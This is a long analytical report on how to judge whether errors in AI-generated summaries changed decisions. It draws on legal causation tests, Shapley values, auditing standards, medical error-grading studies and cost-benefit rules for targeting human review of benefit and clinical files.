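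Officers also choose when to rely on AI, whereas every reviewer in an experiment gets the summary. In a busy office, staff might use summaries mainly for straightforward claims that they would otherwise approve. The experiment's average could then greatly understate the chance that a false summary caused a particular refusal. If staff instead use summaries mostly for weak claims, the average could overstate that chance. A claimant usually has neither the agency's records nor enough trained officers to run an experiment, so the agency is better placed to produce both kinds of evidence.

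## Judging several errors together

Several errors in an AI summary can together change a decision that none of them would have changed alone. In the hypothetical benefit claim, the false walking distance lowered the claimant's score by 4 points and the missing note on night-time care lowered it by 2. Together, they brought the score below the 12 points needed for an award.

| What the reviewer corrects | Score | Decision |
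|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | Refused |
| Walking distance only | 11 | Refused |
| Care note only | 9 | Refused |
| Both | 13 | Awarded |

A reviewer who corrects one error at a time still gets a refusal each time and would call both errors harmless, although together they deprived the claimant of the benefit. The incorrect employer name and the invented guidance don't affect any points, so they make no difference in any combination.

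This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which each of two or more errors was enough on its own to produce the outcome. The claimant would have scored 9 if only the walking distance had been wrong, and 11 if only the care note had been missing.

### Two ways to define a cause

Lawyers faced this problem in cases such as two fires that merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, built on earlier work by Hart and Honoré to develop the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it.

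An award needs 12 points, the claimant gets 7 for other needs, and night-time care can add at most 2. With the false walking distance in the summary, the score can't exceed 9, so these conditions together guarantee a refusal. They no longer do so if the false distance is removed, because the score could then reach 13. The false distance therefore passes the test and counts as a cause. The missing care note also passes, because without those 2 points the score can't exceed 11. The employer's name fails, because any set of conditions that guarantees a refusal still does so without it.

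The test also works when no single error is enough to cause a refusal. Suppose three errors each take 1 point off this claimant's score, leaving 10. Any one error alone would have left 12 points and an award, but any two would have led to a refusal. Each error is therefore a necessary part of a pair that is enough for a refusal. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) give an equivalent example in which a proposal needed two votes and received three.

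If correcting several errors together changes the outcome, some of them may still be harmless. German lawyers have a rule, the "formula of alternatives", under which conditions all count as causes if removing any one leaves the result unchanged but removing them all prevents it. Wright and Puppe object that the rule can include irrelevant conditions. For example, correcting the employer's name, the walking distance and the care note together produces an award, so the rule would count the employer's name as a cause.

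A definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoids this mistake. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed, a group of errors caused a refusal if it meets three conditions:

1. The errors and the refusal actually happened.
2. The refusal would not have happened without the errors, if we hold some other facts (or none) as they actually were.
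3. No smaller group within it meets the first two conditions.

In the benefit claim, the walking distance and the care note together form a cause, and each is "part of a cause". The third condition excludes the employer's name from the cause. Earlier versions of the definition let us test the walking distance while imagining that the care note had been present, so they count each error as a cause by itself. The disagreement is mostly about labels. If "part of a cause" means "cause", the 2015 version and its predecessor differ on only three of Halpern's examples, according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021). The 2015 version is more useful to a reviewer because it identifies which errors have to be corrected together.

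Holding other facts fixed matters when one error acts before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. But his rock never hit, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this pattern preemption and treats it separately from overdetermination.

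Suppose the summary had also falsely stated that the claimant lived abroad, and the officer refused on that ground without filling in the score sheet. The false address caused the refusal. The false walking distance didn't contribute, because the officer never used it. But if the reviewer corrects only the address, the next officer will fill in the score sheet, get 7 and refuse again. Before anyone makes the decision again, a reviewer therefore has to correct even the errors that tracing has ruled out as causes.

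A score sheet makes it easy to see which conditions are enough for a refusal, but nobody can list those conditions as clearly when an official weighs competing reasons. For these decisions, Wright and Puppe suggest asking only whether the official considered the information and counted it in favour of the decision. This resembles the test in *E*, the English case on mistakes of fact, and proving that the official did so may likewise depend on the official's own account.

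### Dividing responsibility between errors

Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide a joint effect among the things that produced it. Imagine correcting the errors one at a time in a random order and giving all the credit to the correction that turns the refusal into an award. If the walking distance comes first, the score goes from 7 to 11 to 13, and the care note gets the credit. If the care note comes first, the score goes from 7 to 9 to 13, and the walking distance gets it. Each error's share is its average credit over all possible orders:

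φ(*i*) = average of [*v*(*S* and *i* corrected) − *v*(*S* corrected)],

where *S* is the set of errors corrected before error *i*, and *v* is 1 for an award and 0 for a refusal. The walking distance and the care note get ½ each, and the other two errors get 0.

A share of ½ doesn't mean there was a 50% chance that the walking distance caused the refusal, since nothing in this example is uncertain. Correcting that error alone also wouldn't give the claimant half the benefit. The shares are equal even though one error lost the claimant twice as many points as the other. If *v* were the score instead of the award, the Shapley values would be 4 and 2.

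A different measure comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains with an election. The degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the thing in question. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote it is 1/6, because five other people would have to switch sides before any single vote mattered. These figures needn't add up to 1.

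| Benefit claim | Corrections needed for an award | Shapley value of each error | Degree of responsibility of each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim, threshold of 12 | Both | ½ | ½ |
| Same claim, threshold of 9 | Either one | ½ | 1 |
| Three one-point errors, threshold of 12 | Any two | ⅓ | ½ |

The Shapley values are the same in the first two rows, although one claimant needs both corrections and the other needs only one. A reviewer who reports these values should therefore also report which corrections produce an award. The values are more useful for dividing costs. If the false distance came from one company's software and the omission from another's, the agency could reasonably charge each company half the cost of redoing the claim.

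Neither measure describes fault. Halpern illustrates the difference with a firing squad of ten in which only one shooter has live bullets and none of them knows which one. That shooter has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what a person knew or should have known.

### How courts and auditors combine errors

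The leading American case on judging omissions together is the Supreme Court's *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995). A jury convicted Curtis Kyles of murdering a woman outside a New Orleans supermarket, and he was sentenced to death. The state had withheld early statements by eyewitnesses, several statements by an informant known as Beanie, and a list of cars parked at the scene that night, which did not include Kyles's. One eyewitness had described a killer of medium build, about 5 feet 4 or 5 inches tall. Kyles was thin and about 6 feet tall, while Beanie was 5 feet 5.

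A lower court had dismissed individual items of withheld evidence as immaterial, doubting, for example, that the list of cars would have made the jury hesitate. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider such evidence "collectively, not item by item", and ask whether there is a reasonable probability that all of it together would have changed the result. Five of the nine justices found that there was, and Kyles won a new trial. They still examined the force of each item separately, because "there is no other way", before judging the combined effect. The list of cars was weak evidence by itself, but it supported an argument that the police had trusted Beanie too readily.

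The justices made prosecutors responsible for judging the combined effect, since only they can know what they haven't disclosed. An agency is in a similar position if claimants never see its AI summaries. It should check the rest of the summary before answering a complaint about one error.

Under the cumulative error doctrine, American appeal courts can overturn a conviction because several mistakes together made the trial unfair, even if each would have been harmless alone. Courts generally count only actual errors, not complaints about correct rulings.

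Auditors have worked out more detailed rules. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives the views of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, on small errors in company accounts. In its example, several errors together overstate a company's net income by 4%, and no item is wrong by more than 5%. The company can't dismiss the errors just because no item passes 5%. It may use a 5% rule of thumb as a first step, but the company and its auditor must then consider each error separately and all of them together.

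A small error can also matter because of its nature, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of loan conditions or triggers a manager's bonus. In each case, the error moves a figure across a threshold, as a one-point error can in a benefit claim.

Some errors can't be added up because they aren't amounts, but the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) still requires British auditors to judge them together, particularly when several concern the same matter. Auditors must also consider whether an error suggests there are others, as when it results from a breakdown in a company's controls. By the same reasoning, the invented guidance in the benefit summary is a good reason to check everything else the tool wrote.

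Auditors have to allow for errors they haven't found. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025) defines "aggregation risk" as the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed the limit for the accounts as a whole. To reduce this risk, auditors work to a lower limit. A benefits agency could use a similar margin. If a claimant scores 11 after every known correction, one undetected error could explain the refusal, so someone should search the file again before the agency confirms its decision.

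The SEC staff and the FRC both reject the idea that overstated expenses can cancel out a material overstatement of revenue, even if the profit figure is right, because investors also use the separate figures. This accounting rule transfers less well to points-based benefit decisions, which depend only on the total. If a claimant's true score is 11, and the summary wrongly takes off 4 points for walking and adds 4 for cooking, correcting only the walking distance gives 15 points and an award the claimant isn't entitled to. The errors cancel out for this decision, but not if another office uses the false walking distance to decide whether the claimant can have a disabled parking permit.

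### Searching for the smallest set of corrections

The cooking example shows why a reviewer should begin with a full correction instead of testing errors singly:

1. Correct every known error, including any that helped the claimant, and make the decision again.
2. If the outcome stays the same, the known errors did not change it overall. Check for more errors if the result was close.
3. If the outcome changes, try each correction alone, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on. Skip any group that contains a smaller one already known to change the outcome.
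4. If there are too many combinations, test the errors in groups.

Errors that helped the claimant should stay corrected during steps 3 and 4, so that they can't hide the effect of the others.

In the benefit claim, correcting all four errors produces an award, but correcting any one alone doesn't. Of the six possible pairs, only correcting the walking distance and the care note produces an award. The reviewer can skip the two groups of three that contain this pair. The other two groups still end in refusal, so an award requires correcting both the walking distance and the care note.

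Four errors have 15 possible combinations of corrections, but 20 errors have 1,048,575. Testing errors in groups is much faster than testing every combination. The reviewer starts from the fully corrected version, which gives an award, and puts the errors back a few at a time. If the decision is still an award, the reviewer leaves that group uncorrected and moves on to the next. If it becomes a refusal, the reviewer corrects the group again and tests its errors one by one.

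Suppose a summary contains 16 errors and the claimant needs two particular corrections to get an award. Putting the errors back into the corrected summary in four groups of four, one group at a time, takes 4 tests. At most two groups will bring back the refusal, and testing their errors singly takes up to 8 more tests, or 12 at most in total. Testing every single correction and every pair would take 136.

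This shortcut finds one smallest set and may miss others. With the three one-point errors, the reviewer can put back whichever comes first and keep the award, so that error looks harmless. In a different order, a different error would look harmless. The reviewer should therefore repeat the search in another order before calling any error harmless.

If an AI model makes the decision, the reviewer compares refusal rates over many runs. Suppose the model refuses the claim 90% of the time with both errors, 85% with the walking distance corrected, 82% with the care note restored, and 30% with both corrections. Correcting only the walking distance lowers the rate by 5 points, and restoring only the care note lowers it by 8. Making both corrections lowers it by 60 points, 47 more than the two separate reductions added together.

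Experiments on people can rarely be this thorough. Comparing these four versions would take 680 decisions at the earlier example's 170 per version, and measuring how the errors interact could take more. An agency that can test only two versions should compare the original summary with the fully corrected one, because a test of any single correction could miss the harm.

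## Grading severity when the decision cannot be repeated

Sometimes a reviewer cannot rerun the decision. A patient who took the wrong dose last year can't go back and take the right one. An AI answer about the news may reach thousands of readers who put it to different uses. A hospital whose software drafts hundreds of notes a day can't ask a panel of doctors to redo every decision that a false sentence might have affected. Someone then has to read the error and judge how serious it is. This grade is a prediction, either of what a rerun would have shown or of how badly the error could have hurt someone.

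### Grading by what happened to the patient

Hospitals graded medication errors long before they used AI to draft notes. One American scale, from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022), has nine categories. The invented examples below concern an AI scribe that records ten times the correct dose of a drug.

| Category | What happened | Example |
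|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | The scribe often mishears doses in a noisy clinic |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | A pharmacist spots the wrong dose |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm | The patient takes one tablet and feels fine |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Blood tests come back normal |
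| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | The patient faints and needs fluids |
| F | Temporary harm and a hospital stay | The patient spends three nights on a ward |
| G | Permanent harm | The patient's kidneys never fully recover |
| H | Treatment was necessary to keep the patient alive | Doctors restart the patient's heart |
| I | Death | The patient dies |

The NCC MERP index classes category A as no error, B to D as errors without harm, E to H as errors with harm, and I as death. Telling B from C requires tracing whether someone caught the error or it reached the patient. The index counts an error of omission as reaching the patient. By the same reasoning, the omission of the note on night-time care in the hypothetical benefit claim reached the claimant, although no officer ever read the note.

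For most of the harm categories, an error qualifies if it "may have contributed to" the harm. This standard is far easier to meet than the but-for test, so a category F error may have made no difference to the hospital stay. The grade also depends on luck, since the same tenfold dose could be category C in a healthy adult and category I in a frail one. Grading by outcome is reasonable for a hospital counting injuries, but it's a poor way to judge how dangerous the scribe is. The main studies of AI errors therefore grade the harm an error could cause.

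### Errors in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) called an error in a clinical note major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. They recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes, most written by GPT-4 from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

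| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of individual errors, but omissions were much more common and made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. On average, there were about two major omissions for every three notes and one major hallucination for every five.

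These averages cover 18 set-ups, some good and some bad. One of the best produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. A different set-up, which had the model list the facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

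Few studies grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for research on AI medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded medical advice, and their mid-2026 revision covers newer models. They took 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists and changed details to protect the patients. For each case they listed what a doctor might plausibly do, such as order a urine test or start a particular antibiotic. That produced 4,249 possible actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9:

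- 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, 8 moderate harm and 7 mild harm.
- 1 means that taking the action could do severe harm, 2 moderate harm and 3 mild harm.
- 4 to 6 means that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.

A language model then compares each AI system's advice with the list for that case. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to keep taking it. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and involving her cancer specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. The researchers present this as the weaker answer.

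Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than no advice.

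The strict automated marking often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as rates of real injury. Doctors also filter what they read, and in the same project many physicians with an AI assistant left its good suggestions out of their plans.

The automated tests ran in May and June 2026, so they are a reasonable guide to recent models, though newer ones may do better. Other 2026 work also found that omissions were common. For emergency stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports mean omission rates of 38.5% for a single model and 24.5% for a team of models. The corresponding hallucination rates were 33.6% and 20.6%.

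An average can hide a model's worst failures. *IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm of omissions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in five of the ten scenarios in the benchmark's emergency group. But it scored the maximum of 4 in one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity safer for people who will do it anyway), while the other five models scored 1 or 2. That score probably comes from a single response, since the benchmark uses one response per model in 42 of its 60 scenarios.

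### News answers without a decision in view

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems 20%. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 81% had some issue, counting minor ones.

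The 45% measures journalistic quality, not the share of answers that would mislead someone into a different decision. Radiodays Europe, a radio conference, gives the example of an assistant that named Francis as Pope in May 2025, after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The answer is wrong, but few people who ask who the Pope is are about to act on the answer. A missing source can also count as a significant issue, even if every fact in the answer is right. This affects the ranking of the assistants, because Gemini's rate of 76%, more than double any other assistant's, was largely due to poor sourcing, according to the EBU.

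The figures also come from 2025 models. For questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first study and this one.

A severity grade would be more useful if it were assigned for a specific reader and purpose. A wrong election date matters to someone planning when to vote, but a historian may check the date anyway.

### How far graders agree

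In the NOHARM study, the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions they judged clearly right or wrong. But Wu and colleagues counted three ratings as agreement if they fell within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore qualified, even though on their scale those mean that omitting the action would be mildly, moderately and severely harmful. So the physicians agreed well about what to do, but the 95.5% is much weaker evidence that they agreed about how harmful a mistake would be.

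By a stricter measure, the three physicians agreed on 84% of actions, meaning that all three gave the same rating or only one differed, by a single point. Even one point can separate severe harm from moderate, so the researchers graded an error as severe only when all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a level. This rule lowers the severe-harm rates, while the strict marking of omissions raises them.

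To rank the AI systems, Wu and colleagues count a moderate error as 8 mild ones and a severe error as 24. They chose these weights because small changes barely altered the rankings. The weights don't come from any measurement of how much worse one injury is than another, so a hospital can't use them to decide how many mild errors to accept to avoid a severe one.

Asgari and colleagues do not report in their main text how often the two doctors disagreed about whether an error was major. This makes the 44% and 16.7% figures harder to trust, because a senior clinician settled disagreements and the final grades don't show which ones were disputed.

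More categories can make disagreement worse. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) describes a test in which users of an error-reporting system sorted 27 scenarios with the NCC MERP index. The researchers recognised that people could interpret some of the index's categories as substantially similar. An agency that only needs to know which decisions to reopen would probably do better with two grades and an "unsure" option than with nine grades.

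### Language models as graders

Grading by hand doesn't scale, so researchers increasingly use language models. Wu and colleagues compared their automated grader with three physicians on 1,410 judgements. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.784 among the physicians themselves.

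The grading model decides only whether a piece of advice covers an action fully, partly or not at all. Physicians had already decided how harmful it would be to leave that action out. The test therefore shows that a model can match advice to a list of actions about as consistently as physicians can, but not that it can judge severity.

The list of necessary actions also helps with omissions. Fox and colleagues found that automated checkers often miss omissions in AI-drafted notes, and the list gives them specific items to check for. But Wu and colleagues needed 29 physicians to produce lists for 100 cases. An agency could not do this for every file, but it could for its most common types of claim.

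*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes having a jury of language models judge harm. A jury can reduce the effect of one model's idiosyncrasies, but its members may all overlook the same thing and agree on the wrong grade. Anyone using a jury should compare its grades with those of physicians, or with reruns, before relying on them.

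### Harmless errors in the trials of innocent people

Judges have been grading errors from the case file for decades, and DNA testing offers an unusual check on their work. In *Judging Innocence* (2008), Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after their convictions. He found written court decisions for 133 of them, all issued before they were cleared. For comparison, he paired each person with a randomly chosen case that had the same charges, state and period but no DNA test.

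| Ruling | People later cleared by DNA | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| A court found an error harmless | 32% (43 people) | 26% |
| The complaint was valid, but the error was harmless | 16% (21) | 11% |
| The complaint was invalid, and any error was harmless | 14% (18) | 9% |
| A court called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" | 10% (13) | 8% |

Judges found errors harmless slightly more often for people later cleared than for the comparison group, though the difference could be due to chance. They should have done so less often if they could tell which errors had helped to convict innocent people. However, the comparison group may include innocent people too. Excluding death penalty cases, courts also overturned convictions at similar rates, 9% for the people later cleared and 10% for the comparison group.

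The figures do not show that judges graded 43 errors wrongly, because a jury that believed a mistaken eyewitness might have convicted even without the error under appeal. DNA evidence can prove that a verdict was wrong without showing which mistake caused it.

Connecticut's highest court held that any mistake in the jury's instructions about the victim's identification of James Tillman would not have changed the verdict. DNA tests cleared him in 2006, after 16 years in prison. The tests can't show what a jury with different instructions would have done, but Wetmore (2026), in *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts’ Integrity*, treats his exoneration as proof that the trial errors contributed to the conviction.

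Garrett's evidence does count heavily against calling an error harmless because the defendant is plainly guilty. Courts referred to the guilt of half of the 133 defendants, all of whom were innocent. In Larry Holdren's case, early DNA tests contradicted an expert's false testimony about hair, but a federal appeals court still called the discrepancy "at most harmless error". An agency makes the same mistake if it dismisses a false statement in an AI summary because the refusal seems obviously right, since its confidence in the refusal may come from that summary.

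Christopher Tapp's case, as Wetmore describes it, is an example of how this can happen. An Idaho court accepted that police had obtained some of his statements unlawfully, but found the error harmless partly because he had repeated his admissions in later interviews. The judges weighed a suspect confession against more evidence of the same kind. In 2019, genetic genealogy led to another man, who confessed, and the courts cleared Tapp.

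Judges can also reach very different conclusions from similar evidence. Oklahoma's criminal appeals court found the errors in Ron Williamson's murder trial harmless, citing his supposed confession and other evidence. According to Garrett, a federal appeals court later described the case against him as "largely circumstantial and hardly overwhelming" and upheld an order overturning the conviction. DNA tests then identified a key prosecution witness as the killer. The two courts were answering different legal questions, so their disagreement is an imperfect test of reliability, but the federal judges recognized the weakness of the case without the DNA evidence.

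### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested a closely related effect in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They gave 112 anaesthetists case histories that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

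Beliefs about the right answer can have a similar effect. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, and said the prints came from a notorious mistaken match. Four of the five experts contradicted their earlier judgement and no longer called the prints a match, though five people are too few to give a reliable rate.

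Although neither experiment involved AI errors or asked people to grade harmlessness, they suggest that the bias can make an error seem either more or less important than it was. A grader who knows that a patient died may exaggerate the importance of a wrong date in the notes, while an official who is sure that a claimant deserved refusal may dismiss a false walking distance.

### Checking the grades

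The simplest safeguard is to hide the outcome from the grader. Someone else should first remove the decision, any later complaint and everything that happened to the person afterwards. Asgari's doctors worked from mock consultations, so there was no real outcome to sway them. Wu's physicians also rated actions without seeing one another's ratings, so a confident colleague could not influence the others' ratings. An agency could test whether hiding the outcome matters for AI errors by giving two groups of graders the same error and telling only one group how the case ended.

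A grader who doesn't know the outcome can't use the NCC MERP index. Hospitals that need to assess both possible and actual harm can have one person grade the possible harm without knowing the outcome and another record the actual harm.

Graders should also write down which decision the error could change, and how. In the benefit claim, a reviewer can check the prediction "removes 4 points, so it wrongly refuses anyone whose true score is 12 to 15", but learns very little from "serious factual error". In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded incorrect next steps in treatment on a five-level World Health Organization scale, from no harm to death, and gave a short reason for each grade. Neither this study nor Asgari's, which also collected written reasons, tested whether writing reasons made the grades more accurate.

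Rerunning a random sample gives the most direct evidence. Suppose graders sort 1,000 errors in benefit summaries into 200 major and 800 harmless ones. The agency picks 50 from each group and reruns those decisions with the error corrected. The outcome changes in 30 of the major cases and 2 of the harmless ones. Applied to all 1,000 errors, those rates give

200 × (30 ÷ 50) + 800 × (2 ÷ 50) = 120 + 32 = 152

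errors that changed a decision. About a fifth of them, 32 out of 152, are in the group the graders called harmless. That estimate is very uncertain, because 2 changes in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, or between 4 and 110 of the 800 errors.

The agency should therefore take a larger sample from the harmless group, even though most of those reruns will not change the outcome. If none of 50 reruns changes the outcome, the true rate of errors that would change it could still be as high as about 6%, or 48 of the 800. If none of 300 reruns does, the limit falls to about 1%, or 8 errors.

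This check works best when reruns are possible but there are too many errors to test them all. When treatment has already been given, a hospital can instead try both versions of the file on fresh reviewers. That tests whether the error would have changed the treatment, but someone still has to judge what injury might have followed.

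## Choosing which errors to fix first

An agency that knows how often each kind of error changes a decision can work out which kind does the most damage in a year:

yearly loss = decisions reached × outcome-change rate × average loss per changed decision.

"Decisions reached" excludes errors that someone caught before they reached a decision. The *outcome-change rate* is the share of those decisions whose outcome changes when the error is corrected. The agency can measure this rate with reruns or fresh reviewers.

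Suppose an agency makes 100,000 benefit decisions a year using AI summaries, and each wrongful refusal costs the claimant £4,000. That is about a year of the standard daily living payment under Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit. CPAG's *Non-means-tested benefit rates* (2026) lists the payment at £76.70 a week. The other figures are invented.

| Kind of error | Decisions reached | Outcome-change rate | Decisions changed | Yearly loss |
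|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong employer | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | £20,000 |
| Omitted care note | 900 | 15% | 135 | £540,000 |
| Wrong walking distance | 300 | 40% | 120 | £480,000 |
| Invented guidance | 200 | 2% | 4 | £16,000 |

The table lists the errors by frequency, with the wrong employer first. The omitted care note causes the most loss, followed by the wrong walking distance, and both cause far more than the other two errors. If the agency got every employer's name right, it would cut its error count by more than three-quarters and prevent five wrongful refusals.

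The £4,000 is the claimant's loss. A wrongful refusal saves the agency money, so an agency that looked only at its own budget would have no reason to fix either of the top two errors. Underpayments are substantial in practice. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that mistakes by officials at the Department for Work and Pensions led to an estimated £1.2 billion of underpayments and £1.1 billion of overpayments in 2025-26.

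The next step is to compare the loss from each type of error with the cost of fixing it. Suppose a program that compares walking distances with the medical records costs £50,000 a year and stops 90% of those errors, preventing £432,000 of losses. A fuller search for care notes costs £300,000 and finds half of the omitted notes, preventing £270,000. The agency should buy the first and look for a cheaper version of the second, even though omitted care notes do more damage.

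A rule that automatically reversed decisions relying on invented guidance would change the ranking. The agency would have to remake all 200 of those decisions, although only four would come out differently. At £500 of staff time each, this would add £100,000 to the £16,000 loss. Checking whether a cited document exists also costs little, so this error could reasonably be fixed first.

### Deciding which files to check

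If the agency can't prevent an error, it can pay someone to look for it. Suppose checking the walking distance against the medical records costs £10 a file. Checking all 100,000 files would prevent 120 wrongful refusals and save £480,000. That is £4.80 a file, less than half the cost of the check.

Suppose that 110 of the 120 changed decisions are among the 10,000 files nearest the threshold. Checking only those files saves £440,000, or £44 a file. Checking the other 90,000 files, which contain the remaining ten changed decisions, would save about 44p a file.

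These figures are correct only if a check catches every error. If officers miss 40% of the false distances, the saving near the threshold falls to £26.40 a file, which still justifies the check. Checking those files stops being worthwhile only if officers catch fewer than 23% of the errors. For the full set of files, checking costs more than it saves even if officers catch every error.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a general version of this calculation. Let *q* be the probability that an item is correct, *c* the cost of reviewing it, *L* the loss from an error, and *r* the probability that the item is still wrong after review. Review is worthwhile if

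*q* < 1 − *r* − *c* ÷ *L*.

With a £10 check and a £4,000 loss, a check pays if its chance of preventing a wrongful refusal is above *c* ÷ *L*, or 0.25%. If checks are perfect, that chance is 0.12% across all files and 1.1% near the threshold, so checking pays near the threshold but not across all files. The required chance is lower when the check is cheaper or the loss is larger, so no single cut-off suits every entry in a file.

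The agency has to choose files by their recorded scores, which the errors may have distorted. Checking only scores of 8 to 11 would cover anyone refused only because a false walking distance lowered their score by 4 points, but it would miss the claimant in the running example, who scored 7 because of two errors. Extending the check down to 6 would cover anyone who lost up to 6 points.

Officers should check the statements that carry points rather than a random selection. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) shows that with a fixed number of checks, adding true statements around a false one makes a summary more likely to pass and makes the pass less informative. If a summary contains one false statement and an officer checks five statements at random, the summary passes half the time when it has ten statements and seven times in eight when it has 40.

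People and software may also check less carefully if they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, whereas reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up. Believing the lower figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of work later, assuming each missed error took 600 minutes to fix. The experiment was small and the reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the figures may not carry over to officials. Still, an agency that tells its staff the tool is nearly always right shouldn't assume that their checks will catch every error.

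### Evidence on targeting checks

Checking near the threshold has some experimental support. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved that the value of consulting a human reviewer equals the expected loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing what the reviewer knows. If nothing the reviewer might report would change the choice, the review has no value, however expert the reviewer is.

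One study estimated the value of radiologist review on 500 chest X-rays. It used existing readings by five radiologists for five conditions, giving 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. It then varied how harmful a missed disease was assumed to be relative to a false alarm, which changes how probable a disease must be before treatment makes sense. When the two errors were treated as equally harmful, the radiologists' opinions tended to be most valuable in the cases where they added the most information. When a false alarm was treated as five times as harmful as a missed disease, review had no estimated value for 18 of the 25 pairings. Even among the cases where the model and radiologist disagreed most, an average of 97.4% had no estimated value from review.

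Shah and colleagues also compared ways of choosing 10% of cases for review. When missed diseases and false alarms counted equally, choosing by expected value produced 8.8 more correct decisions per 100 cases than no review. Choosing the cases nearest the threshold produced 7.4 more, and choosing at random produced 3.9 more. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, choosing by expected value and choosing the cases nearest the threshold did about equally well. An agency that can't model what its officers would find can therefore get much of the benefit by reviewing the cases nearest the threshold.

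Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, added another consideration, whether a reviewer can put the error right. They ranked AI answers by

(risk of error × ease of correction × severity) ÷ cost of review.

The test had 720 answers, half of them wrong, and capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by this formula both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. However, the evidence could correct about 43 of the answers selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by the formula.

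Despite this improvement, the formula left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because the researchers had rated some serious errors as hard to correct. In one set of results, all 60 answers that distorted the scope of a claim stayed below the cut-off. An agency using such a formula should hold back any serious error that it can't easily correct, or pass it to someone senior, instead of leaving it at the bottom of the queue.

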